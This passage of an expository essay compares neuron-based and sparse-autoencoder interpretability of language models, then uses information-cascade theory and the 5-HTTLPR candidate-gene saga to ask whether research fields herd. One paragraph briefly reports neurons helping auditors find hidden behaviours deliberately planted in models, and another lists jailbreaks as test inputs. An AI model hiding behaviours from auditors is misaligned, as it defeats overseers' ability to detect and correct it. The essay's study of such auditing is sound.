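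According to Leiphone, Cammarata tested superposition more directly by cutting one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. If superposition occurs, a layer that small should pack unrelated features into the same neurons. Instead, all ten neurons stayed interpretable and each covered more, including one that merged ten detectors for curves at different angles. This counts against superposition, but less than it may seem to, because the tiny networks of Elhage and colleagues stored extra features only when those features were rare, and this layer mostly handled curves, which occur in nearly every photograph.

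Cammarata argues that most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. A neuron in a language model that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explanation is risky because a determined reader can find some path between almost any two things. Leiphone's example runs from rapeseed flowers to broccoli through yellow objects, round objects and dogs in flower fields. Such a chain is convincing only if the steps appear in that order during training. Cammarata says he has now watched neurons grow and the pattern holds wherever he has looked.

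### Circuits made of neurons in language models

Most of the neurons in a language model sit in blocks called MLPs, one per layer. Neuron $i$ computes an activation $h_i$ and contributes that amount of a fixed vector $w_i$ to the block's output:

$$m = \sum_i h_i w_i$$

The model adds $m$ to the residual stream, a running total that carries information from layer to layer.

In a January 2026 study that appeared at the ICML conference, Arora and colleagues noticed that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features had used the numbers in $m$ as the neuron baseline. Each of those numbers mixes contributions from every neuron in the block. The activations $h_i$ are a more natural choice because the network applies its nonlinear step to each of them separately.

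They tested this on subject-verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They ranked the units by estimated influence on the choice of verb, kept the top few, and fixed all the others at their average values. The score, called faithfulness, is

$$F = \frac{d_{\text{circuit}} - d_{\text{none}}}{d_{\text{full}} - d_{\text{none}}}$$

where $d$ is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb to the wrong one, with only the circuit working, with no units working, or with all of them. If the full model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the disabled one by 0 and the circuit by 3.8 (invented numbers), faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also removed the circuit and left everything else in place, which should destroy the preference if the circuit really does the work.

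In Llama 3.1 8B, switching from $m$ to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons were still slightly worse than SAE features until the researchers changed how they estimated influence. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, and the neuron circuits were as small as the SAE circuits. Much of the apparent advantage of SAEs in this kind of work therefore came from a weak baseline, as it did in some of the probing results.

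Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and the sentences came from four templates. The researchers also tried a two-step question, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons.

### How many neurons have one job

A small circuit could still consist of neurons that nobody understands, so the share of readable neurons is a separate question. The most quoted figure is Cammarata's for Qwen3-32B, an open model. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", and estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

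Comparing the 90 percent figure with 2023's 1.7 percent exaggerates the change, because the models, tools and scoring all differ. The unit being counted also differs, since a neuron whose poles each have one job may have two unrelated jobs. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is considered a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He included a number partly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

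In November, Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, published more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of its many specialised blocks, called experts. When the team zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, the model's loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 percent. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the computation those activations took part in, and found that most neurons had either a single role or one dominant role.

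Finally, they had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and checked what another model could do with it:

- Given the description, the model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations guessed from the description, they repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired. This covers strong activations only.
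- The model could write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest to pass. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the description "American places" would separate the passages that activate it from random ones nearly as well as "Colorado" would. The substitution test is harder, because activations predicted from a vague description are wrong on individual words. The team accepts that some neurons are polysemantic.

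*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". It would look polysemantic if judged only by what activates it. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This is a weaker claim than one concept per neuron, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

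Shone and Dunlap, who did the work at Anthropic, also examined two other old reasons for avoiding neurons. One was that representations seem to change from layer to layer, but they found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The other was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They confirmed that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

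*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work, which the evidence above does not show. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs have much the same weakness. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered. Their practical advantage is that they come with the model, so nobody has to train a dictionary or collect labels.

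### Objections to the case for neurons

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post, extended the measurement to 23 open models. It counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9 percent. In four families of dense models (those without mixture-of-experts layers), larger models had to keep a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them.

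| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share dropped from 37.9 to 21.5 percent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. For someone trying to follow a computation, the number matters more than the share, and 286,000 neurons for one token is far more than a person could read. A particular behaviour may need far fewer, as the 200-neuron circuit for verbs suggests. The study also found that Goodfire's model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons, rather than 7.8 percent, when the count includes a block that Goodfire had left untouched. These results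 limit the claim that neurons are sparse, but they don't address whether each neuron is readable.

Another objection concerns the text on which researchers test neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people wanted interpretability to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so an account of neurons should hold up on unusual inputs. It suggests tests such as gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. DeepMind's experiment on harmful requests is a reason to take this seriously, because the flaws of SAEs showed mainly on unfamiliar prompts. A 2.9 percent rise in average loss could also conceal a large effect on rare inputs.

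Other critics think that most of the work would remain even if neurons were readable. According to a report by Newsroom America (2026) on the reaction to Cammarata's essay, Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought the underlying problems were as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90 percent, because someone could know what nearly every neuron responds to and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them together produce a plan or a lie.

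It is also possible that neurons are readable and superposition is real. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Counting supports the claim about the stream. A large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, all writing to a stream of a few thousand dimensions. If most of them stand for different things, their output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. The evidence for readable neurons therefore undermines the case for SAEs trained on MLP blocks much more than the case for those trained on the residual stream.

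### Papers that assume a premise

While SAEs dominated, many papers assumed that neurons were a poor place to start. Arora and colleagues write that most earlier work on circuits used either coarse components or sparse dictionaries "out of a belief that the neuron basis is uninterpretable". Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still begin *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* with the premises that models use superposition and that neurons are polysemantic, then study a problem that arises if both are true. This is normal, since nobody can re-establish everything in each paper, but an outsider shouldn't count such a paper as further evidence for its premises.

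A paper tests a premise only to the extent that its result would probably have been different if the premise were false. A team that trains an SAE would expect to find some interpretable dictionary items whether the neurons were tangled or readable to begin with, so finding them gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 for "neurons are unreadable". A hundred independent papers with a ratio of 1.01 each would give a combined ratio of only 2.7, while three independent tests with a ratio of 1.5 each would give 3.4. In practice, the papers aren't independent, since many use the same few models and the same free SAEs.

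The 2023 neuron ratings were real tests, because neurons could have scored high. But the field mostly failed to repeat them as models and tools improved. The premise made repeat tests less likely, since it seemed to leave little reason to build better tools for neurons or to check whether the usual neuron baseline was fair. So the number of papers relying on the premise kept growing, while the evidence for it changed little after 2023.

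Some researchers kept studying neurons even when SAEs were most popular. In October 2024, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. This was a reason to look at neurons again, though it didn't prove that they were readable, because an expert's description of a muddled neuron is also poor, and the description of the "John" neuron fails to mention John. Transluce, the organisation behind this work, also produced Arora and colleagues' study, first released in November 2025, which inneratom-ai credits with showing that neuron circuits can be small and faithful. Cammarata's essay therefore popularised a conclusion that others had already partly reached.

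Another widely shared premise also has less support than its popularity suggests. Much of interpretability assumes that a direction in activation space has a stable meaning, with a longer vector expressing more of the same concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks depending on how much of it one adds. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third. Hewitt optimised these vectors for the purpose, so a model's own directions may behave better, and he accepts that some do. But SAEs and linear probes both rely on this assumption, as does reading a neuron's output vector as meaning "John", so switching from SAEs to neurons won't help if the assumption fails badly.

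### Whether the move to neurons is itself herding

So far there is more excitement about neurons than published work. Shone and Dunlap observed in late November that few interpretability tools are built on them. Leiphone reports that within a day of the release of Cammarata's essay, a well-known OpenAI researcher called it an important moment in the history of science. Some of what drew people to SAEs could also draw them to neurons, whether or not the claims about neurons are correct. The topic has a prominent advocate with a striking story, and a student can start immediately without downloading an SAE dictionary.

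The best evidence against herding is the work that came before the essay. Transluce's results can't have been a response to Cammarata's October post, and they concern Llama models, while Goodfire's main results on language models concern Qwen, so a quirk of one model family probably doesn't explain both. The case for independence is otherwise weaker. Cammarata is an author of both Goodfire publications. Shone and Dunlap published less than six weeks after the essay, and we can't tell from the dates alone whether they had begun before it. Linsefors gives her own theoretical reasons but also relies on a result from Goodfire.

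An outsider could learn more by asking whether each newcomer tried to read neurons in its own model before switching, or only cited the 90 percent figure. The outsider could also ask how many other groups tried neurons and gave up.

Researchers could test the central claim by asking raters to judge sets of text without knowing whether a neuron, an SAE item or a random direction had selected them. They would need to decide in advance what counts as one job and how weak an activation to include, and the texts should include the unusual kinds that testingthewaters lists. If neurons scored no better than random directions, the 90 percent would mostly reflect the raters' ability to find a theme in any set of texts.

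inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90 percent claim. If the figure turns out to be much lower and researchers keep moving to neurons at the same rate, that would be a sign of herding, unless they can point to results of their own that justify the move.

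## A laboratory experiment on copying, and how little unanimity can prove

An outsider can rarely tell which researchers in a field tested a method before adopting it and which only followed others. Economists have studied the same problem in a laboratory, where the experimenters know what evidence each person had. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, asked people to guess which of two urns had been chosen at random, and paid them only for correct guesses. Urn A held two light balls and one dark ball, and urn B held two dark balls and one light. Each player privately drew one ball from the chosen urn, put it back and announced a guess. Later players heard the earlier guesses but never saw which balls the earlier players had drawn.

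A player who relied only on their own ball would be right two times in three. Suppose the first two players both guess A and the third draws a dark ball. The third player does best to ignore the ball and guess A too, and so does everyone afterwards. This is an information cascade, in which each person rationally ignores their own evidence and copies those before them. Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses gave later players a reason to copy. If the first two players draw the misleading colour, the cascade settles on the wrong urn. In theory, this should happen in one in five cascades with these urns.

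Since the experimenters didn't pay anyone for agreeing, the players had no financial reason to conform for its own sake.

### How a cascade starts

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) set out the theory independently. The simplest version appears in a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021). In it, one of two options, A or B, is better, and at the start each is equally likely to be the better one. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability $q > 1/2$. People choose one at a time, seeing all the earlier choices but not other people's signals. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own signal.

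A signal for A multiplies the odds that A is better by $q/(1-q)$, and a signal for B divides them by the same amount. With the urns, $q$ is 2/3 and the multiplier is 2. The first person follows their signal, so the choice reveals it. If the second person's signal agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and they follow their own signal, so the second choice is also revealing. The third person then faces one of these situations:

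| Earlier choices | Odds of A from those choices | Odds after a private signal for A | Odds after a private signal for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| One each | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Both B | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 8 |

After two choices of A, the third person chooses A whatever their signal, so the fourth person learns nothing from that choice. The fourth person is therefore in the same position as the third, with odds of 4 to 1 from the first two choices and one private signal, and also copies. The same reasoning applies to everyone who comes later.

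If the first two people disagree, their signals cancel and the third person is in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one option leads by two. To find how often it is right, take people in pairs. Both members of a pair have the right signal with probability $q^2$ and the wrong one with probability $(1-q)^2$. Otherwise they split, and the next pair starts from even odds. Splits favour neither option, so the probability that the cascade is right is

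$$\frac{q^2}{q^2 + (1-q)^2}$$

When $q$ is 2/3, this is $(4/9)/(5/9)$, or 0.8. Cascades also start quickly. At this value of $q$, there is a 91 percent chance that one has begun after six people, and on average only 3.6 people use their own evidence.

Copying is sensible for each person because it raises their chance of being right from 67 percent to 80 percent. But it hurts those who come later, because they never learn what the copiers knew. The cascade is right 80 percent of the time however many people join. If eleven people instead chose without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be right 88 percent of the time, and that figure would approach 100 percent as the group grew.

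The outcome also depends on the order in which people choose. Four signals in the order A, A, B, B lead everyone to choose A, and reversing the order leads everyone to choose B. Banerjee gives an extreme example in which a hundred people choose between two neighbouring restaurants. They all start out believing there is a 51 percent chance that restaurant A is better. Ninety-nine of them have private signals favouring B, but the remaining person chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so the second person follows the initial belief and chooses A, and all hundred end up there.

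### The evidence in a unanimous crowd

Suppose an outsider sees everyone in a long line choose A. In this model, that happens whenever the first two people had signals for A, which has probability $q^2$ if A is better and $(1-q)^2$ if B is. The likelihood ratio is therefore

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^2$$

For $q = 2/3$ the ratio is 4, the same as for two independent signals that agree. The number of people doesn't appear in the formula, so a thousand unanimous people are no stronger evidence than two. An outsider who gave A a 25 percent chance should move to 57 percent whether two people agree or a thousand do. If ten people chose independently and all chose A, the ratio would be $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and the same outsider should move above 99 percent.

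| Chance that one signal is right | Chance that a cascade is right | Likelihood ratio, unanimous cascade of any size | Likelihood ratio, ten independent people who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 60% | 69% | 2.25 | 58 |
| 67% | 80% | 4 | 1,024 |
| 75% | 90% | 9 | 59,049 |

The figure of 4 depends on what people do when their evidence is balanced. In the original version by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, they flip a coin. The second person's choice is then weaker evidence of what that person saw, so a cascade is right only 71 percent of the time and the ratio falls to 2.5. In Banerjee's restaurant example, one person choosing A is enough to make everyone else choose it, so the crowd's choice reflects a single signal. If that signal were as good as a ball from the urns, the ratio would be 2.

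A well-informed leader can also make a crowd's agreement less informative. If the first person's signal is right 70 percent of the time and everyone else's is right 67 percent of the time, everyone after the first person defers to them. The crowd's ratio is then $0.7/0.3$, or about 2.3, which is lower than the 4 it would be if the first person's signal were also right 67 percent of the time. The 2021 survey mentions an old remedy. According to the Talmud, judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges would commit themselves before hearing the senior ones.

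The urn players saw their private signals for free. The survey shows that if a signal costs anything, the second person won't pay for it, because following the first person is at least as good a choice whatever the signal turns out to be. Nobody after that pays either, so everyone relies on the first person's evidence, and the ratio is again 2.

Popularity can lose even that value as evidence when rejections are hidden. The survey describes a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people see how many others have adopted something, but not how many considered it and declined, and don't know their own place in line. In a large population, a cascade of adoption is then almost certain whether the thing is good or not, so the likelihood ratio of its popularity is close to 1. The result weakens if people have some idea of their position, because someone who arrives late and sees few adopters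 can infer that others declined.

Players in laboratory experiments copy each other less than the theory predicts, which makes their agreement more informative. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments and found that players usually stuck with their own signal when they would have done better to follow others. The average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. An ideal reasoner would do so at anything above even odds.

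In the urn game, a third player who draws a dark ball after two guesses of A faces odds of 2 to 1 in favor of A, so we might expect some such players to guess A and others B. If half of them follow their own ball, the third guess of A has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, compared with 1 if they all copy. If the next seven players behave the same way, ten unanimous guesses have a ratio of about 24. This is probably too high, since players have less reason to trust their own ball as the crowd grows, but it is still far below the 1,024 for ten independent guesses.

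### Opinions with shared errors

People can make the same mistake without copying one another, for example if they read the same paper, trained in the same group or tested a method on the same model. This makes their agreement weaker evidence, and a standard calculation shows by how much.

Suppose $n$ people each estimate how useful a method is. Each estimate is the truth plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two people have correlation $r$. The error of the average then has variance

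$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

The average of $m$ independent estimates would have an error variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With a correlation $r$ of 0.2, ten opinions are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, a hundred to 4.8, and a thousand to just under 5. The effective number never exceeds $1/r$. Adding 900 people to the hundred therefore adds less than a fifth of an independent opinion, while adding one person whose errors are unrelated to the others' adds a whole one, provided the outsider judging the opinions gives that person enough weight.

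The formula is easy to misuse because $r$ is the correlation between errors, not between opinions. Researchers who all think well of a method because it works have similar opinions, but their errors may be unrelated. Estimating $r$ would require past judgements that were later shown to be right or wrong, and a young field has few of them. An outsider can at least ask how many of the researchers would have made the same mistake if, say, their shared software had a defect.

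### When copying helps, and how cascades break

Conformity does less damage when it comes after independent judgement. If three people each have a signal that is right two times in three, and all then adopt the majority view, each is right 74 percent of the time instead of 67. Using a mathematical model, the philosopher Kevin Zollman found in 2010 that conformity makes people more reliable in some settings and less reliable in others.

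Banerjee shows that a large population can do better if the first few people choose without seeing anyone else's choice. Their choices then reveal their evidence, which everyone who chooses later can use. Separate groups offer a similar benefit. If two communities with no contact each fall into a cascade on A, and $q$ is 2/3, an outsider who can see both should multiply the two ratios of 4 to get 16. If one settles on A and the other on B, the ratios cancel out.

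Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch think disagreement between places is one reason to suspect a cascade, and give the example of tonsillectomy. For decades surgeons routinely removed children's tonsils, although no controlled studies had prompted them to start. In England in 1938, surgeons in some regions did the operation half as often as the national average and those in others did it three times as often. The only explanation investigators could find was a difference in medical opinion. Children's need for the operation probably didn't vary that much. But surgeons in a region may have had the same teachers or been paid the same way, so the pattern doesn't prove that they were copying one another.

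If everyone could see all the private signals, later people would almost always choose correctly. Seeing the results of earlier choices also helps, but only with options that someone has tried. The 2021 survey describes a model with two options in which everyone sees every result. One option pays either 1 or −1, and the other pays 2 or −2. If the first option pays 1 and the second looks unpromising, everyone may stay with the first and never learn whether the second pays 2. Philosophers have studied this problem with models of scientists who share results across a network.

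Because a cascade contains so little evidence, a little new evidence can break it. Suppose a thousand people have followed one another in choosing A, and $q$ is 2/3. The odds from their choices are only 4 to 1. Someone then publishes a finding against A that is as informative as one private signal, which lowers the odds to 2 to 1. The next person with a private signal for B is at even odds and follows that signal. Choices depend on private evidence again, and the crowd may reverse. In a calculation by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, with signals that are right 75 percent of the time, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81 if there are no public findings. An average of one public finding along the way raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98.

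They also describe 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village who were offered a hybrid seed with three times the yield. None grew it in 1945 and 60 percent did in 1947, but by 1949 the share had fallen to 3 percent because the villagers had decided that the maize tasted worse. This may have been a cascade that broke, or it may have been ordinary learning, since people who grow and eat a crop don't need to infer its quality from their neighbours.

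Cascades are fragile only if people realise how much copying has gone on. The survey discusses a model by Bohren in which people badly underestimate the copying. They count each new follower as fresh evidence, so their confidence grows with the crowd, and they can become certain of the wrong option.

### How well the model fits researchers choosing methods

Some of the assumptions fit research well. Researchers enter a field one after another and can see from published papers what others have chosen. Banerjee cites academics who work on "hot" topics as an example of people following others, and thinks it may be realistic to assume that researchers know the full history of earlier choices. Much of researchers' private evidence, such as failed trial runs and hunches from using a method, never becomes public, and decisions to reject a method mostly go unrecorded. The result about costly signals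 also applies, because testing a method properly can take months.

Banerjee found that rewarding originality, as academia does, delays herding but does not prevent it. In the case he analysed, the first person to back the right option gains much more than later ones. This gives people with their own evidence a reason to hold out for longer, but they still join once enough others have chosen the same option.

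In other ways, researchers are better placed than the urn players. They publish results as well as making choices, and a result that tests the disputed claim can end a cascade of any size. They can also change their minds, while each person in the model chooses only once. Their evidence also varies in strength. According to the survey, if private signals are sometimes strong enough to outweigh any crowd, a wrong consensus eventually ends, although it may take a very long time.

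Researchers can also divide their effort, giving a method a tenth of their time or all of it. In theory, when people's choices vary smoothly with their confidence, others can infer their evidence and the group can learn the truth. But outsiders see papers, not how researchers divide their time, and they count a paper by someone with serious doubts about a method the same as one by an enthusiast.

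The model's most doubtful assumption is that people want only to pick the better option. Free software, jobs and mentors also attract researchers to a method, and these attractions often grow as more people use it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch point out that this kind of conformity becomes sturdier as it spreads, while a cascade stays as fragile as when it began. A field's reaction to modest new evidence is therefore a clue to why its members chose the same method. We would expect a cascade to end in a sudden turn, like the one against sparse autoencoders in 2025. If a field barely reacts to several good negative results, its members probably had reasons for using the method that didn't depend on whether it worked.

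## Candidate-gene studies, and whether popular subjects give less reliable results

Publishing results should protect a field from the cascades of the urn game, but it didn't in research on the genetics of depression. For more than twenty years, hundreds of teams studied whether one well-known gene contributes to the disorder, and most reported that it does. They had collected data rather than simply copying one another's choices, and the data had seemed to support the link. The largest test of the idea then found no sign of an effect.

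### How a candidate-gene study works

Researchers estimate from twin studies that genetic differences account for about 37 percent of the variation in people's risk of depression, so there was good reason to look for the genes involved. In the 1990s, examining a person's whole genome was too expensive for a large study, but a laboratory could cheaply test which version of a single gene someone carried. In a candidate-gene study, researchers pick a gene they have a biological reason to suspect. They find a place where its DNA commonly differs between people, called a polymorphism, and record which variant each participant has. They check whether one variant is more common among people with the disorder than among those without it. The usual standard for a positive result is a p-value below 0.05, which means a gene with no effect would produce a difference at least that large less than 5 percent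 of the time.

The favourite candidate for depression was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. The most common antidepressants block this protein. A stretch of DNA next to the gene, called 5-HTTLPR, comes in a short and a long version, and the short one makes the gene less active. Both versions are common and easy to tell apart in the laboratory, so 5-HTTLPR was a sensible place to start.

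According to the Slate Star Codex blog post *5-HTTLPR* (2019), a 1996 study linking the gene to depression prompted dozens of replication attempts. A team that already had DNA and questionnaires from a few hundred people could test another gene or outcome at little extra cost. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013, a search for papers on genetic associations with depression returned more than 1,500 results, and researchers had tested almost 200 genes. Few groups reached the same findings. Other researchers had pooled the studies of 26 genes and found statistically significant associations for seven.

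### The 2003 study of genes and stress

Early attempts to replicate the serotonin finding gave inconsistent results. To explain this, a team led by Avshalom Caspi and Terrie Moffitt proposed in 2003 that the short version might make people more vulnerable to stress rather than cause depression by itself. Earlier work on mice, monkeys and human brain scans supported this idea.

The team used a long-running study of people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, and had suitable genetic data on 847 of them. When the participants were 26, the researchers counted how many of 14 kinds of stressful event, such as problems with money, housing or relationships, each had experienced since turning 21. They also interviewed participants about depression in the past year.

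The gene alone did not predict depression. But among people with four or more stressful events, 33 percent of those with at least one short copy had been depressed, compared with 17 percent of those with two long copies. The p-value for this interaction (how much the gene changed the effect of stress) was 0.02 for symptoms and 0.056 for diagnosed depression. Only 29 people had two long copies and four or more stressful events, so the 17 percent is about five people.

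Caspi's team wrote that speculation about clinical uses was premature until others had replicated the findings. By July 2018, other publications had cited the paper more than 8,000 times.

### From one study to hundreds

Researchers soon looked beyond the gene's effect on depression. Slate Star Codex lists seven studies of its effect on the amygdala, a brain region that handles negative stimuli, and others that linked it to insomnia, post-traumatic stress, Alzheimer's disease and a tendency to feel nostalgic. Some teams studied how the gene and stress interacted with a third factor, such as sex or another gene. Like the papers that took unreadable neurons for granted, much of this work built on the original claim without testing it. Companies also began selling genetic tests, at up to $2,000 each, to help choose an antidepressant. One popular test used seven genes, including this one.

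Duncan and Keller were early sceptics. Their 2011 paper, *A Critical Review of the First 10 Years*, examined all 103 studies of this kind from 2000 to 2009. The median study had 345 participants, and 65 percent of the studies reported positive results. The first study to test a particular combination of gene and environment found a significant effect 96 percent of the time, but attempts to replicate such findings succeeded only 27 percent of the time. The failed attempts also had larger samples than the successful ones. If the effects had been real, larger studies should have found them more often.

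Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, didn't settle the matter. The table below covers five on the interaction between 5-HTTLPR and stress, with Risch, Karg, Sharpley, Bleys and Culverhouse as lead authors. Most of the figures come from *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review of reviews.

| Lead author and year | Data | Interaction with stress |
|---|---|---|
| Risch, 2009 | 14 studies, 14,250 people | Not found |
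| Karg, 2011 | 54 studies, 40,749 people | Found |
| Sharpley, 2014 | 81 studies, 55,269 people | Found |
| Bleys, 2018 | 51 studies, 51,449 people | Found, but small |
| Culverhouse, 2018 | 38,802 people | Not found |

The three positive meta-analyses pooled published results. Sharpley's combined p-values across studies, so if researchers had tended to publish only their successes, the total would look convincing whether or not the effect was real. Culverhouse's team obtained the original data from each participating study and analysed it following a plan it had set in advance. Risch's team reanalysed original data on 10,943 people, including unpublished information, according to NIMH's *Much Touted Depression Risk Gene May Not Add to Risk After All*. Medscape reports that in Risch's analysis each stressful event raised the odds of depression by a factor of 1.41, while the gene's factor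 was 1.05, too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect. Both teams that went back to the original data found no effect, though the meta-analyses covered different sets of studies, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Researchers also disagreed about whether papers described their results fairly. A 2016 study by de Vries and colleagues concluded that authors often presented negative results as positive in their abstracts, and that other researchers cited such papers more. *Bias in the measurement of bias* (2016) replied that the study's methods exaggerated the problem and that the vast majority of papers disclosed mixed and negative results.

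### The test on 620,000 people

In 2019, a team led by Richard Border of the University of Colorado Boulder tested the candidate-gene approach on data from 621,214 people. The data came from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health information on about half a million volunteers, and from an international consortium of psychiatric geneticists. The smallest sample in the team's main analyses was 62,138 people, 180 times the median sample size in Duncan and Keller's review.

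The team selected all 18 genes that it found had been studied at least ten times in connection with depression. It registered its plan in advance, used eight measures of depression, and looked for interactions with childhood trauma, adult trauma, poverty and other kinds of adversity. It set a lenient threshold for significance, so that nobody could say the test was too strict to detect a real effect.

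5-HTTLPR had no detectable effect, alone or in combination with adversity. Childhood trauma multiplied the odds of lifetime depression by 1.66, and carrying the short version of 5-HTTLPR multiplied that effect by 0.99 (p = 0.92), where 1 means no difference. Of the 16 polymorphisms the team tested individually, one passed the significance threshold on one measure, but its effect was so small that detecting it reliably would take more than 100,000 people. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely related to depression than other genes.

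Slate Star Codex counts about 450 earlier studies of 5-HTTLPR, most of them positive. These studies were far too small to detect effects of the size geneticists now think is typical. In a large 2018 genome-wide study, the variant with the strongest evidence multiplied the odds of depression by 1.044. A study needs about 34,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual threshold. By the same calculation, a study of 345 people would have about a 6 percent chance. A variant with no effect would pass the same test 5 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result from such a study is about 1.2, even if nobody has done anything wrong. About a fifth of the positive results for a real variant would point in the wrong direction.

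### What defenders replied

McGuffin, Alsabban and Uher (2011) had argued in an editorial that there was probably a real but small effect once other factors were taken into account. The main objection to Border's study was that it measured stress badly. Vrshek-Schallhorn and colleagues (2019), in *Large Sample Sizes Cannot Compensate for Mismeasured Environments in Gene-by-Environment Research*, pointed out that huge studies rely on short questionnaires, while experts on stress prefer long interviews. By one estimate, questionnaires capture only 16 percent of the variation that interviews do. A larger sample reduces the harm from random error, but not from systematic error such as lumping together different kinds of stress. In some of the team's own data, the gene had opposite effects depending on whether the stress involved other people.

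*Conceptual Issues in Psychiatric Gene-Environment Interaction Research*, a letter responding to Duncan and Keller, presents a related idea, that the short version makes people more sensitive to their surroundings in general, so they do worse in bad conditions and better in good ones. If this is right, the two effects could cancel out in a study that mixes good and bad conditions.

Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement Error Cannot Account for Failed Replications of Historic Candidate Gene-by-Environment Hypotheses*, simulated the 16 percent error in the measures of both stress and depression. They still had more than a 90 percent chance of detecting an interaction that was modest by the standards of the earlier literature. Their stress measures had also predicted depression strongly, which they couldn't have done if they were mostly noise. If the short version helped some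 people and harmed others, depression scores would usually be more spread out among people who carry it, and they were not.

They also described how the hypothesis had changed. In the 1990s, researchers proposed that the gene affected depression directly. When that failed to replicate, they proposed that it acted only under stress, and when that failed, only under particular kinds of stress. A later example is *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk*, which pooled 22 studies and found the interaction only when the stress was chronic and researchers had measured depression within a year of the stress ending.

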